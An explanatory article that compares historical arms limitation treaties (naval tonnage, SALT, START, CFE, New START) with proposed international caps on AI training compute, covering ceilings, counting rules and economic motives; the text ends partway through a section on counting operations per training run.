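# Quantitative arms limitation treaties as models for caps on AI compute

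## The treaties and the proposals to cap compute

A quantitative arms limitation treaty is an agreement between states that sets a numerical limit on some part of each state's armed forces, such as the number of its missile launchers or tanks, or the total tonnage of its warships. The main examples run from the naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. In the 2020s, some AI researchers began to propose the same kind of limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model.

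An agreement's ceiling is the highest number it allows, and its unit of account is the thing it counts. Because a ceiling leaves some weapons legal, checking it takes different evidence from checking a ban. A photograph of one missile is evidence of a violation if two states have banned that type, but a photograph of one launcher doesn't show whether a state has exceeded a limit of 2,400. To check that limit, each side needs a count of the other's whole force, and both need to agree on what counts as one launcher. Negotiators often combine ceilings and bans. SALT II, the second agreement from the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, sets a ceiling on launchers and bombers and also bans missile launchers on the seabed (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

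A ceiling can apply to a party's total or to each single item, and the Washington Treaty set both kinds. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits the United States to a total of 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and forbids any single capital ship above 35,000 tons. Both limits use standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

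### Nine agreements and their numbers

| Agreement | Parties | What it counted | Headline ceiling | Signed | In force | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Tons of capital ship and aircraft carrier | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 6 Feb 1922 | 17 Aug 1923 | 31 Dec 1936 |
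| London Naval Treaty | The same five signed; the new tonnage ceilings bound only the US, Britain and Japan | Tons of cruiser, destroyer and submarine | Cruisers: 323,500 tons for the US, 339,000 for Britain, 208,850 for Japan | 22 Apr 1930 | 27 Oct 1930 | 31 Dec 1936 |
| Second London Naval Treaty | United States, Britain and Dominions, France | Size and guns of each ship, with no totals | 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns per capital ship | 25 Mar 1936 | 29 Jul 1937 | Term to 31 Dec 1942; war overtook it in 1939 |
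| SALT I Interim Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers of long-range missiles | Freeze on land (1,054 US, about 1,618 Soviet); at most 710 US and 950 Soviet on submarines | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 |
| SALT II | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 18 Jun 1979 | Never | Term would have ended 31 Dec 1985 |
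| CFE Treaty | Members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, later their successors | Five kinds of conventional equipment in Europe | Per group: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | No formal end; Russia left on 7 Nov 2023 |
| START I | United States, Soviet Union; then the US, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Deployed missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 |
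| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | United States, Russia | Strategic nuclear warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 | 24 May 2002 | 1 Jun 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 |
| New START | United States, Russia | Deployed warheads; missiles, launchers and bombers | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 |

The Washington treaty's 525,000 tons was a limit on replacement tonnage, and the fleets would approach it as old ships were scrapped. Britain at first kept more than that, with 22 capital ships totalling 580,450 tons. Even so, the treaty's schedule for the United States alone listed 28 ships for scrapping, 13 of them unfinished, although each power could convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers.

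The London treaty of 1930 extended tonnage ceilings to smaller warships. In its first article, as given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers also agreed to lay down no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. Japan had left the negotiations by the time of the second London treaty in 1936. The remaining powers dropped limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. Even the 14-inch gun limit, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, has a proviso in case a party to the Washington Treaty stayed out.

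The Interim Agreement of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting additional fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972. It gave no figure for these launchers, so each side's ceiling was the number it already had or was building. The narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts this at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. SALT II would have replaced the freeze with equal limits, but it never entered into force. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would stay within its limits, until the United States repudiated that commitment in 1986.

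With START I, the negotiators moved on to limiting warheads. The treaty attributed warheads to weapons through counting rules, which assign a number to an item regardless of what it actually carries. In the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a heavy bomber that carries nuclear weapons other than long-range cruise missiles counts as one warhead, however many bombs are aboard. The treaty's ceilings came down in three steps over seven years. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing, and the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* traces how four successor states took its place before the treaty could take effect.

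SORT was much less detailed. Its ceiling was a range. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* records that Russia had entered the talks wanting definitions and counting rules like those in START. The deadline for reaching the range was 31 December 2012, but New START superseded SORT in February 2011, before that deadline arrived. The Council of American Ambassadors' *Key Facts About the New START Treaty* says New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is 74 percent lower than START I's. The arithmetic is right, but the two treaties count bombers differently, so the percentage does not measure the fall in actual weapons.

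The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty is the only one of the nine treaties whose main ceilings applied to groups of states. The figures in the table come from the US government's summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal*. The treaty's preamble gives numbers twice as large, such as 40,000 tanks, because it adds the two groups together.

### Training compute

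Developers make a modern AI model by running an optimisation procedure over a very large body of data, which adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at each step. The work consists of simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and computer scientists call each addition or multiplication a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. The two are related by a product:

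training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. In the example, the chips use a fast 8-bit number format and run at half their peak speed, so each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Together, the 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, a developer would need about 13,000 chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months.

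That last figure is the main reason proposals to limit AI so often settle on compute. A large training run takes thousands of chips that are expensive, specialised and, in the largest data centres, hard to hide because of the power they draw. Few firms can make them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is the leading producer, so an inspectorate could track new chips from the factory. A developer can also estimate how much compute a run will use before it starts. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy.

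Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability, which also depends on algorithms and data. As methods improve, the same amount of compute yields more capability each year. A compute cap, meaning a ceiling on training compute or on the chips that supply it, therefore limits only one of the factors that determine capability.

### A draft agreement with numbers in it

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train AI, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI and a moratorium on such development by everyone else. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which developers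 have extra duties, but it does not prohibit training above that threshold.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most complete treaty text so far. They aim to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs it.

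The draft's central rule, the Strict Threshold, bars every party from conducting or permitting a training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit was low even when they chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by their count between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the limit. They set it so low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. A low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, which will make a future model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than a present one.

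Models that exist before the agreement need a separate rule. A navy could scrap a surplus battleship, but developers have published the weights of many large models, and no government can recall the copies. The draft allows people to keep using existing models but limits further training of each one (post-training) to 10^23 FLOP, to keep anyone from improving them much.

Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is legal under supervision. The developer's government must report the run in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing before it starts, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP there is no oversight. Scher and colleagues picked that figure because models of this size have so far looked harmless and because hobbyists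 would not reach it by accident. They also expect inspectors to learn from the supervised runs how fast algorithms are improving despite the agreement's separate restrictions on AI research.

The limits on training would be hard to enforce without control of the chips, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The threshold is far below the thousands of chips a frontier run needs because about 400 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The same run would take two years on 16.

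Scher and colleagues rely on the arms treaties throughout. They cite the Washington Treaty and START I as proof that states have accepted ceilings below what they already owned. Under the Washington Treaty, states scrapped dozens of capital ships, and under START I, each side phased out more than four thousand warheads. They also cite both treaties as precedents for states declaring what they have. In their view, precedent shows that governments can agree to a mechanism and carry it out, but leaves open whether it would work for AI.

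The draft also resembles these treaties less than the citations suggest. START I and the Washington Treaty's 525,000-ton limit capped totals. The 10^24 limit applies to each run separately, and the draft's articles on training and chips do not cap a country's total chips or the number of runs it may conduct. Closer precedents are the Washington Treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues also mention and which limited each US and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. A party to the draft could train any number of models in the supervised band, as long as the inspectors approved each one.

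No compute cap between states is known to be in force as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They also proposed a staged version that starts with transparency measures, which governments might accept sooner.

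## Finding a reason to accept a ceiling: how far saving money carried the treaties

In 1921 the most pressing reason to limit navies was money. The largest naval powers had begun or planned a new generation of capital ships during and just after the First World War, and then the world economy slumped. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a US Navy history, judge that financial concerns were the main reason the victors avoided another arms race.

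### Three navies in a slump

Japan was under the greatest strain. Its navy wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, according to the historian John Maurer in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest). The Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had championed the sixteen ships, but when he heard of the American invitation, he said that Japan had no chance of building them and that he wanted to scrap the plan (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

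British output fell by 9.7 percent in the same year, and newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. Prime Minister David Lloyd George still gave the Admiralty money in March 1921 to start four of the eight capital ships it wanted. The naval history site Navy General Board puts the sum at £15 million out of an estimated £75 million.

The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress didn't want to pay for one. The Marine officer and historian Jon Hoffman wrote in 1991 that Congress rejected President Wilson's 1919 plan to double the 1916 building programme, slowed work on ships it had already approved, and voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. President Harding privately told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused a deal, the United States would race them. Britain and Japan therefore faced a ruinously expensive race that they would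 probably lose.

The table compares naval budgets before and after the treaty. The first American figure is from the Taranaki Daily News' *American Naval Budget* (1921). Leo Amery, the minister in charge of the British navy, gave Parliament the second American figure and the British figures in a debate recorded in Hansard (1923). William Bridgeman, who held the same post in 1925, gave the later Japanese share in Hansard (1925).

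| | Before the treaty | After it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $395 million (appropriations bill, February 1921) | Nearly $320 million (estimate for 1923–24, without naval aviation and some other items) |
| Britain | £83.4 million (net estimate, 1921–22) | £58 million (net estimate, 1923–24) |
| Japan | Almost a third of national spending (1921) | About 15 percent of national spending (1924–25) |

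The treaty may not have caused all of these savings. Costlow argues that arms control usually ratifies cuts that governments have already decided on. Since 1919, for example, the British cabinet had told the armed services to plan on no great war for ten years. The British accounts allow a rough estimate of the treaty's share. In Hansard (1922), Austen Chamberlain told the Commons that the navy's planned spending for 1922–23 had fallen by about £19.4 million, excluding the cost of dismissals. Stopping four battlecruisers under the treaty accounted for £11.1 million, and other economies for £8.3 million. He warned against separating the two too sharply, because the cabinet had both in mind when it set the budget.

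Amery estimated that without the treaty, new battleships would soon have added £15 million to £20 million to the net estimates. He was defending his own department's record, but Britain had already committed money to the four ships, so at least part of the saving was real. He also reminded the House that the treaty did not limit spending or manpower. The navy had gone well beyond its terms by cutting nearly 20,000 officers and men and 10,000 dockyard workers. Costlow's claim fits the United States better, since Congress was underfunding the fleet before anyone proposed a ceiling.

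### The savings of 1930

Herbert Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, began work on the London treaty before Wall Street crashed in October 1929, so the Depression can't have been their original motive. It did make the financial argument more urgent. In December 1929 Hoover warned Congress that without an agreement the country faced about $1.2 billion of naval construction over six years, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

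Hoover's estimates of the saving depended heavily on what he compared the treaty fleet with. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, estimated that the treaty fleet would cost $550 million to $650 million over six years. He compared this with the $1.4 billion to $1.75 billion it would have cost the United States to match the fleet Britain had proposed at the failed Geneva conference of 1927. He claimed a saving of up to $1 billion, including upkeep. But in the same statement he said it had been hopeless to expect the American public to support building on the Geneva scale, which means the country would never have spent much of that billion anyway. Three months later Hoover (1930), in *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty*, compared the treaty fleet with the existing American programme instead, and the saving on construction came to a little over $500 million.

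MacDonald put the savings at about £50 million from building no battleships before 1936, £4 million from scrapping surplus ones early and £13 million from smaller ships (Hansard, 1930). He told the Commons that he would have accepted even a larger fleet to end competition, and would have called it a saving. He also wanted steady work for the dockyards, because a burst of orders in one year left men idle two or three years later.

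The Depression affected the American fleet mainly after the treaty. According to Hoffman, Congress cut construction funds in 1931 at Hoover's request and provided none in 1932 or 1933. Hoover requested no new ships during his presidency.

### Below the ceiling, then up to it

By the end of 1933 the United States was far below its treaty allowance of 1,186,000 tons of warships. It had 1,038,660 tons in total, but 288 of its 372 ships were past the age at which the treaties allowed replacement (20 years for a large surface ship, 13 for a submarine). U.S. Naval Institute (1966) puts the modern part of the fleet at 708,550 tons, or 60 percent of the allowance.

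The United States built less than the treaties allowed, a further reduction that U.S. Naval Institute (1938) describes as self-imposed. It did so partly to save money and partly in the hope that other powers would follow its example. Costlow adds that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that might have to be scrapped under the next treaty. When a treaty sets a fixed ratio between fleets, a country can upset the balance by building too little as well as too much. When the treaties ended, Japan had as much carrier strength as the United States, although the ceilings allowed it only three-fifths as much.

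Building warships then became a way to create jobs for the unemployed. In 1933 President Roosevelt took $238 million from a relief fund to build 32 naval vessels, according to a U.S. Senate document. Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933* describes how this money revived a shipbuilding industry that had languished since 1922. The title of the Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 sets the composition of the US Navy "at the limits prescribed by those treaties" (GovInfo, 1934). Critics in Congress objected that the bill had no cost limit, and its supporters replied that cost was secondary. *Time* put its cost at $750 million to $1 billion over seven years.

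The Act made the treaty maximum a building target but provided no money. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that Congress had only approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength and that later Congresses would have to fund the ships. They funded much of the program, and the Naval Institute's 1938 article calculates that the total would reach 69 percent of the permitted tonnage by June 1939. The article cites this as evidence that the country was not in a naval race. Battleships lower the figure because the treaties had barred their replacement until the end of 1936. Without battleships, the same table gives 90 percent.

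The threat had changed elsewhere too. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the navy's share of government spending rose from 15.4 percent that year to 25.5 percent in 1936. Takahashi Korekiyo, who as prime minister had welcomed the savings from the Washington treaty, was finance minister again and resisted the increases until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. In Britain, MacDonald himself announced a big-navy policy, as Time reported. Once the treaties had expired, Congress measured the US navy against the fleets of possible enemies and raised its authorised strength in 1938 and again in 1940.

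The order of events complicates the case that ceilings adopted to save money are fragile. The United States stopped saving in 1933 and 1934 but still kept to the ceilings, and Roosevelt was hoping for further reductions when he signed the Vinson-Trammell Act. The treaty system broke down because Japan left it. The Japanese officials who wanted to save money were the same ones who wanted to keep the treaties, and they lost both arguments to the same opponents.

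A shared interest in saving money may also have kept the powers cooperating long after they had stopped trusting each other, if they ever had much trust. Costlow himself reports that Japan began to treat war with the United States as inevitable in its defence policy at the time of the Washington treaty. Yet Japan completed no new battleship during the fifteen-year building holiday, and its naval construction reached a postwar low in 1930–31 under a government committed to both the treaties and cutting spending. Japan did cheat on the size of some cruisers. Hoffman concludes that the ceilings restrained Japan more than they restrained its thrifty rivals, whose fleets would have been no larger without them.

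Costlow blames the treaties for some of that thrift and thinks the slow rearmament that followed gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before its opponents caught up. Hoffman's evidence is stronger for the early years, when Congress was cutting the navy before it had a treaty to cite. By the late 1920s, the effect of the treaties is hard to separate from the desire to save money, since politicians who wanted to spend less could also cite the next conference as a reason to wait.

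### Buying support for SALT, and the Soviet burden

By the 1970s American advocates of arms control hoped that limiting one weapon would remove the need for another. In 1971, when the United States was already deploying the Poseidon submarine missile, a Senate statement in the Congressional Record argued that an early limit on missile defences would have made Poseidon unnecessary and saved about $4 billion.

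SALT I gave the United States few weapons programs to cancel. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared for the signing, present the agreement as a way to stop part of the Soviet build-up "while we continue our own programs". The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, went further, telling reporters on 6 June 1972 that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for offensive weapons including the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine, later called Trident.

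President Nixon discussed this with his advisers later that month, according to the Office of the Historian's transcript, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*. He wanted the new weapons but thought Laird had been too threatening in tying them to ratification. He also said that the limit on offensive missiles conceded nothing, because Congress would never have paid for a crash programme to catch up with the Soviet Union. If he was right, the limit also saved very little money.

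The same conversation contains a minor parallel to Vinson-Trammell, which authorized building the US Navy up to its treaty limits. The accompanying treaty on missile defences allowed each side two sites, one of them around its capital. Secretary of State William Rogers doubted that Congress would fund a site at Washington and called it a waste of money, though perhaps one with some psychological value. Nixon wanted to build it anyway, because he thought that leaving it unbuilt after negotiating for it would send the Russians the wrong signal. The United States never built it.

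The Soviet economic motive was much stronger by the time of the CFE Treaty. CIA analysts in the 1980s put Soviet defence spending at about 15 to 17 percent of national output. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, without asking for anything in return. The CFE talks opened three months later. As in 1921, a government short of money had begun to cut before it had a treaty. Hoffman, who argued for a naval agreement in 1991, expected Moscow to honour one for similar reasons: lower spending would support a failing economy, and a smaller army would ease tensions among the Soviet nationalities.

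### What compute costs and what it earns

AI developers' bills are now so large that they might seem to create the same motive. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in November 2026, against third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments run to 2045, and most of the longer-term ones are expected after 2030. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

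Unlike the battleships of 1921, computing capacity earns money. A finished battleship brought a treasury no income and kept costing it money for crew, fuel and repairs, so a government that cancelled one kept the whole saving. A company that gives up chips also gives up the revenue they could have earned. The governments that signed the Washington treaty were paying for the ships themselves, whereas Anthropic's customers and investors pay for its data centres, so that spending isn't in a government budget for a finance minister to cut.

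A cap on training alone would reduce companies' income less. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would let them keep selling access to their existing models. If a developer trains its next model mainly because its rivals are training theirs, a common limit could save all of them that expense, which is close to MacDonald's argument about fleets. Anthropic's total doesn't show how much such a limit could save, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers.

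Existing contracts reduce how much AI developers could save by accepting a cap. Britain saved £11.1 million in a single year by stopping work on four ships. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the company's commitments is subject to conditions or termination rights. If a cap left Anthropic with capacity it could not use profitably, it might still owe much of the rest, and would have good reason to lobby against the cap. A collapse in AI revenue could instead make developers want relief from the race. But they might then cut their spending without a treaty, as Congress did after 1918, and a cap agreed at such a moment would still have to hold when revenue recovered.

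## Choosing what to count

The unit a treaty used determined which fleets looked equal and which features a designer could add without using up the allowance. It did not change how much money cancelling a battleship saved.

### Tons and guns

The Washington negotiators could have weighed each ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American delegates objected because their ships needed the range to cross the Pacific, while Italy built ships for short trips in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry the oil.

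Standard displacement, which leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, was the compromise. HMS Nelson, which Britain built to the treaty's limits, could carry about 3,800 tons of oil, more than a tenth of its treaty weight. Excluding fuel helped the United States, and also Britain with its distant colonies. Long-range ships were still at some disadvantage, because their fuel tanks and the extra hull around them counted. The Naval Marine Archive's *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* describes how the French and Italian navies continued to give up range for speed and armament in their cruisers. Doing so saved them less treaty weight than it would have if fuel had counted.

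Even with a definition in the treaty, nobody could be sure that two navies were weighing the same things. In Hansard (1931), the Admiralty told Parliament that it allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings. It didn't know what other navies allowed, or how many shells per gun and days of provisions they included. The allowance for men made little difference, because a crew of 1,300 comes to about 186 tons, or half a percent of a 35,000-ton ship. Shells for the largest guns weighed nearly a ton each, so a different assumption about ammunition could matter more.

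The treaty also measured old and new ships differently. Ships already completed in 1922 kept their national tonnage ratings, as a minister explained in Hansard (1929). His questioner expected the new method to reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships considerably, so a new 25,000-ton ship could be larger than an old one with the same rating. The United States also stretched the definition. It listed the carriers Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons when they displaced 36,000, on the grounds that a 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships also covered converted ones.

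The chief delegates knew that tonnage was a rough guide to fighting power. Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship Mutsu, and the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, replied that Britain and the United States would then have to build as well. According to Navy General Board, the delegates used the 1916 battle of Jutland as a dividing line and treated ships designed with its lessons in mind as more "efficient". Britain's Arthur Balfour argued that Hood, his country's largest warship at 41,200 tons, was not a true post-Jutland ship because its design predated the battle. He asked for two very large new ships and offered to scrap more old ones. Hughes thought this would upset a balance in which equal tonnage meant roughly equal power. They agreed that Britain would build two ships of 35,000 tons and scrap four older ones.

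Once those ships were complete, Britain would have 558,950 tons of capital ships to America's 525,850, according to the lists in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States. America would have more heavy guns, 192 to Britain's 166, by the sum of the rows in StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*. (The article gives the American total as 180, which is an addition error.) But many of the British guns were larger, so Britain would still lead by weight of metal, 142.6 to 135.3. StrategyPage prefers the gun count and concludes that the treaties left the US Navy the strongest of the three largest navies.

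The treaty limited the calibre of guns (the diameter of the barrel) to 16 inches on capital ships and 8 inches on smaller warships, but it didn't limit how many guns a battleship could carry. The negotiators meant 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns as maximums for cruisers, but designers soon treated them as the standard. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) called the result an abnormal type, no better at scouting than a smaller cruiser and worse at stopping torpedo attacks.

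### Launchers and throw-weight

The SALT negotiators counted launchers, mainly because they were visible to satellites. A missile with one warhead therefore counted the same as a missile with ten. The difference became important when both sides began fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow each warhead on a missile to strike a different target.

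American critics of SALT wanted to count throw-weight, the weight a missile can lift towards its target. The Soviet Union had built much larger missiles. Its SS-18 could lift about 8.8 tonnes, compared with about 1.1 for the American Minuteman III. Paul Nitze, who had resigned from the American SALT delegation in 1974, argued that the Soviet Union could use this capacity to carry more or larger warheads whenever it chose, so the two sides could have equal numbers of launchers while the Soviet advantage grew.

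Defenders of the agreements replied that the United States had chosen smaller missiles because its warheads were lighter and more accurate. Through the 1970s it also had more warheads than the Soviet Union, which a comparison by throw-weight would hide. Both sides' arguments are sound, because a count of warheads describes what a force can do now, while throw-weight is a better guide to what it could do after a few years of refitting.

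START I limited the number of missiles, bombers and warheads on each side, and also capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes, according to the treaty text from the US State Department. It allowed each side at most 154 heavy land-based missiles with 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile. Only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet the throw-weight limit. Such a limit rewards a country for making lighter warheads, and the United States was ahead in making them.

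The CFE Treaty counted whole items rather than weight. An old Soviet T-55 and a new German Leopard 2 each counted as one tank toward the ceiling. This made counting simple, but it gave every army a reason to scrap its oldest tanks first and fill its allowance with its best. NATO members coordinated this by passing surplus modern tanks to allies, who destroyed older ones, so the alliance ended up with fewer tanks but better ones on average.

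### How START counted warheads

A whole-item count is more misleading for missiles and bombers, because one aircraft can carry a single bomb or twenty cruise missiles. START I dealt with this by attributing warheads to each weapon, in four steps:

1. Count the launchers. Each deployed launcher counts as containing one missile, even if a crew has taken the missile out. A new silo starts to count when the builders have poured its concrete, or 12 months after digging begins if that comes sooner.
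2. Multiply by the number for the missile type. The two governments listed a number for each existing type. For a new type, it is the largest number of re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere) in any flight test. A test in which the missile goes through the motions of releasing a warhead counts as a release.
3. Add the bombers. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counts as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. These discounts cover the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers; any beyond that count at the number of cruise missiles they can carry. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counts as one.
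4. Compare the total with the ceiling of 6,000, and the missile warheads alone with a separate ceiling of 4,900.

If warheads were counted only from flight tests, a country could test a huge missile with one warhead and add more later. For most new types, therefore, the number of warheads attributed to a missile also has a minimum based on throw-weight. The minimum is 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 180 kilograms, 800 ÷ 180 is about 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads even if it has only flown with one.

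The bomber count depends on each aircraft's purpose, so the U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* sorts heavy bombers by armament and purpose. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, START I excluded 37 Soviet Bear D aircraft from its count after Moscow gave assurances that they had only maritime equipment.

New START replaced the attributed numbers for missiles with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually aboard each one. It counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, although the largest could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule and argued that it freed many places under the ceiling, which either country could use for warheads on fast ballistic missiles because the treaty had no separate limit for them.

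New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* makes a related criticism. A country already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range, with 1,700 warheads, seemed to need to remove only 150 to meet the new ceiling of 1,550. Under the bomber rule, it might not have to remove any. For example, 60 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons would count as 60 warheads but could carry 960.

The rule had a practical defence. Both countries normally kept their bombers' nuclear weapons in storage, so counting only the weapons aboard would have put most bombers at zero. Counting one per aircraft overstated the number aboard on an ordinary day, though it greatly understated the number bombers would carry in a war.

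### One pair of forces, five rankings

The effect of these rules is easiest to see with two invented countries, A and B.

| | Number | Warheads attributed to each under START I | Weapons carried by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missiles | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| A: bombers with bombs only | 20 | 1 | up to 16 |
| B: missiles | 300 | 4 | 3 |
| B: bombers with cruise missiles | 60 | 10 | up to 20 |

Suppose also that each of A's missiles can lift one tonne and each of B's can lift three.

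| Unit | A | B | Larger force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and bombers, as in SALT II | 520 | 360 | A |
| Throw-weight, in tonnes | 500 | 900 | B |
| Warheads by START I rules | 1,020 | 1,800 | B |
| Warheads by New START rules | 1,020 | 960 | A |
| Weapons with every bomber full | 1,320 | 2,100 | B |

B's count under START I is 1,800 (300 × 4 for the missiles plus 60 × 10 for the bombers). Under New START, the same force has a count of 960 (300 × 3 plus 60), a drop of almost half. With a ceiling of 1,000 under New START rules, A would have to remove 20 warheads and B could add 40, although B can carry 780 more weapons than A.

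Even the last row depends on a counting convention. If it counted only the weapons aboard on a normal day, when every bomber is empty, A would lead by 1,000 to 900.

Each unit also gives the two countries different reasons to change their forces. Under the SALT II rule, A has good reason to put more warheads on each missile. Under START I, it can add bombers armed with bombs, each of which counts as one warhead. New START counts cruise-missile bombers the same way, so B could move warheads from its missiles to its aircraft and report a reduction.

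### Operations, chips and power

A compute treaty could count the operations in each training run, the hours that chips work, the chips a country owns, or the electricity available to run them.

**Operations per run.** Existing laws and bills mostly count the operations used in a training run. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Without the word "integer", a developer could have avoided the rule by training with whole numbers. California's legislature added cost as a second measure. The bill it passed in 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million.

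A limit on the size of each training run doesn't cap the number of runs a country conducts. It also encourages developers to get more capability from each operation, chiefly through better algorithms and data. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, would capture some of these improvements. For such reasons, Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny rather than be an end in itself. A misplaced trigger causes some unnecessary paperwork or a late inspection, whereas a misplaced ceiling forbids harmless models or permits dangerous ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that officials would ideally update a threshold as algorithms improve.

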